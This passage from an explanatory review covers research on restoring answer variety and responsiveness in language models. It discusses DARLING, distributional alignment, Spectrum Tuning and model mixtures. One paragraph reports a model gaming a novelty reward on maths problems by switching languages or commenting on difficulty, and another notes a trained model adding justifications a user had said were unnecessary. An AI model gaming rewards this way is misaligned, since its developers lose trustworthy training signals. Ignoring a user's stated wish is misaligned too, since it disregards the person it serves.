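DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model, but it increased the number of different answers from the larger one by 44%. The larger model's result is better evidence that training can undo some of the sameness in a finished assistant.

The gains in the table overstate the method's effect, for two reasons. First, DARLING also omits a scaling step from the standard training procedure. Removing that step from quality-only training of the smaller model raised its quality score to 52.6%, so more than half of DARLING's lead in quality came from this change. Second, DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to score variety, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that this kind of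 classifier labels as different.

A separate creative writing test offers some reassurance. DARLING raised the smaller model's rating from 636 to 905, compared with 659 after quality-only training, although the model had not been trained specifically on creative writing. The researchers also trained other models on maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after quality-only training. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 61.0% at least once, compared with 53.4%. Because these models were trained directly on maths, the results show that the method works there too, but not that variety learned on everyday requests carries over to maths.

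One printed example shows a possible drawback of the training. A user asks for a single online shop that sells leather wallets and says there is no need to explain the choice. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. These answers were more varied and arguably more useful, but each included a long justification that the user had said was unnecessary.

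The results depend heavily on how the reward defines "different." When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word phrases instead of different meanings, the smaller model's count of different answers reached only 3.59. On math problems, the model often earned this reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

Dhingra warns that training for one aim can damage another. A reward for variety, for example, could encourage wrong answers to factual questions. In DARLING's maths training, a wrong answer gets a quality score of zero, so it receives no reward however unusual it is. For questions that a computer can't check, this protection depends on how accurately a model scores quality.

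### Training towards a target

Instead of rewarding any good answer that is rare, a developer can specify how common each answer should be. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to reproduce how people had answered questions. The training minimises

loss = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

where P(y) is the share of people who gave answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. In one survey question, about 54% of Americans called education spending a top priority, 34% called it important, 8% a lower priority, and 4% opposed it. A model that matches those shares has a loss of 1.03. One that puts 97% on the top answer and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 2.14, so always giving the modal answer is a poor strategy.

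Jo used 1,506 questions and kept some aside for testing. On those, the distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. Choosing the best single temperature for all the questions reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the survey results.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered, such as "Besides books, name something people read". On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap.

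Training on one survey topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, especially related ones. For example, training on answers about politics helped with questions about trust in institutions. Effects on other tasks were less predictable. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell after survey training but rose after *Family Feud* training. But after *Family Feud* training, about a third of the model's short stories broke off early and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline, probably because it had learned to keep everything short. A larger model might be affected less, but Jo tested only this one.

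Training for variety and training for agreement are closely related. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes a general method that covers both. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the software samples a group of answers, uses them to calculate a target share for each answer, and turns those targets into a reward. For variety, the target share can be inversely proportional to how often each answer appeared. If six answers out of eight were rivers and two were thieves, the target would be 25% rivers and 75% thieves. For a maths problem, the target can favour the most common answer instead, so the same procedure trains for agreement.

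This training also needs a target distribution of answers. Surveys provide one for public opinion but not for business strategy. Even a model that perfectly matched a whole country's answers would still draw its answers to the 30-year-old investor and the 70-year-old one from the same distribution.

### Training a model to use what it is told

DARLING rewards distinctness by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a model could earn the full reward for distinctness by suggesting the same eight strategies to both the steelworks and the bakery. The quality score would discourage this only if it penalised unsuitable advice.

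In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) come closest to training for responsiveness. They separate three abilities: covering many valid answers, matching a given spread of answers, and changing the answer when the prompt contains new information. To test the last, which they call steerability, they gave a model a task description and several examples, such as one person's survey answers, and asked it to predict the next example.

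Ordinary post-training often made this worse. In 76 comparisons between a base model and its finished version, accuracy fell significantly in 35 and rose in 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, it rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The finished models could still use examples to work out what a task required, but they were worse at overriding their expectations when the examples differed from them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for the prompt to shift. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the earlier arithmetic on sharpened probabilities.

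As a remedy, they train a base model on about 50,000 sequences drawn from more than 40 sources. Each sequence usually begins with a description, followed by examples from one person or process in random order, and the model learns to predict each example from what came before it. It has only the description when predicting the first example, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. As it sees more examples, it does best by adjusting its predictions to them.

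The table shows how accurately three models predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey when given 1 to 21 of each person's other answers. The new training did not include this survey.

| Model | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Spectrum Tuning gains two to four percentage points over ordinary post-training, and most of that gain only restores the base model's ability. Across all 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new tasks, it was as accurate as the base model in 10, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. It assigned better probabilities than the base model in 14 of the 15.

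This is evidence that training can help a model adapt to an individual, but there is much less of it than there is for training that increases variety. The models predicted survey answers and similar data rather than giving advice. They also learned a special format with no chat training, so they can't directly replace an assistant. A more direct approach, which none of these studies took, would be to train on pairs of situations that differ in one decisive fact, such as having six weeks of cash instead of three years, and then test the model on facts that weren't in its training data.

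### Using a less heavily trained model

People who can't retrain a model may be able to choose one that has lost less variety. Dhingra cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which people's essays differed more in meaning when written with a base model than with a finished assistant. The steerability results also suggest that a base model can follow a person's examples better than its finished version.

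Using a base model takes more work, because it needs a fixed layout such as the descriptions and worked examples that Sorensen and colleagues supplied. A company could build such a layout into its software, but it would also have to filter out the model's extra mistakes.

Small assistants involve a similar trade-off. The table compares four models that Liu and colleagues tested on real user requests, using their prompt that asks for all possible answers. Coverage again combines the number of different answers with their quality.

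| Model | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.9 | 3.9 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |

The smallest of these models has the highest coverage because many mediocre answers can together cover more than a smaller number of good ones. It suits a company that will filter a long list before anyone reads it, but someone who will read only three suggestions is better off with one of the larger models.

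### What a second model adds

Suppose software sends each request to a model picked at random from a group. If M is the model and Y the answer, the entropy identity becomes

H(Y) = H(Y|M) + I(M;Y)

The mixture's variety equals the average variety within each model plus an amount that depends on how much the models differ. If two models both output "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%, mixing them adds no variety, but if one model has those percentages reversed, mixing adds 0.53 bits. The more similar the models are, the less mixing can help. The extra variety also depends on which model replies, not on who is asking, so it doesn't make the advice more responsive.

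*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain in a field where experts often disagree. Sixteen models from ten families each explained the difficulties of 15 invented psychotherapy patients, choosing from a list of ten therapeutic approaches. The 16 models' explanations of a case had an effective number of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for 16 explanations from a single model.

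"Fewer than two voices" exaggerates how alike the answers are, because the figure comes from embedding similarity, which can be high even between answers with different ideas. If every pair among n answers has similarity s, the formula uses one share of (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and n − 1 shares of (1 − s)/n, and calculates the effective number from them as before. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Sixteen answers with this similarity would score only 3.9, even if each contained a different idea. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but it suggests that 1.69 should be compared with a maximum of about 4, not 16.

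The gain of 0.26 over one model is also a minimum, because the single model's prompts listed the approaches in different orders, which added some variety to its answers, while all 16 models in a panel saw the same order. Even so, about 69% of the models in a typical panel chose the same therapeutic approach, which is good evidence of convergence that doesn't depend on embeddings.

The cases that a therapist had designed to allow several interpretations produced no more varied answers than the others. Either the measure misses differences of interpretation, or those cases were less open than intended, which is possible because nobody had checked the labels independently. Which model stood out most also depended on which other models were included. GPT-4o was the most unusual in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in only 20% with 16 models. Someone looking for a dissenting answer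 therefore can't rely on the same model to provide one in every setting.

Liu and colleagues tested mixtures of models with a total of 50 answers per request. The best single model covered 23.8%, and so did splitting the answers between the two best models. Choosing the best model for each request covered 33.0% when every choice was correct. A program trained to predict the best model covered 26.3%, or 26.7% when it picked two.

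Larger mixtures brought no further gain when the researchers knew which models were best. In a small test with ten requests, coverage was 27.1% with the best model alone but 22.5% with all 18, because the weaker models took up part of the fixed total. When the researchers picked models at random, coverage rose from 20.9% with one model to 24.3% with ten. Mixing therefore helps most when the user doesn't know which model suits the request.
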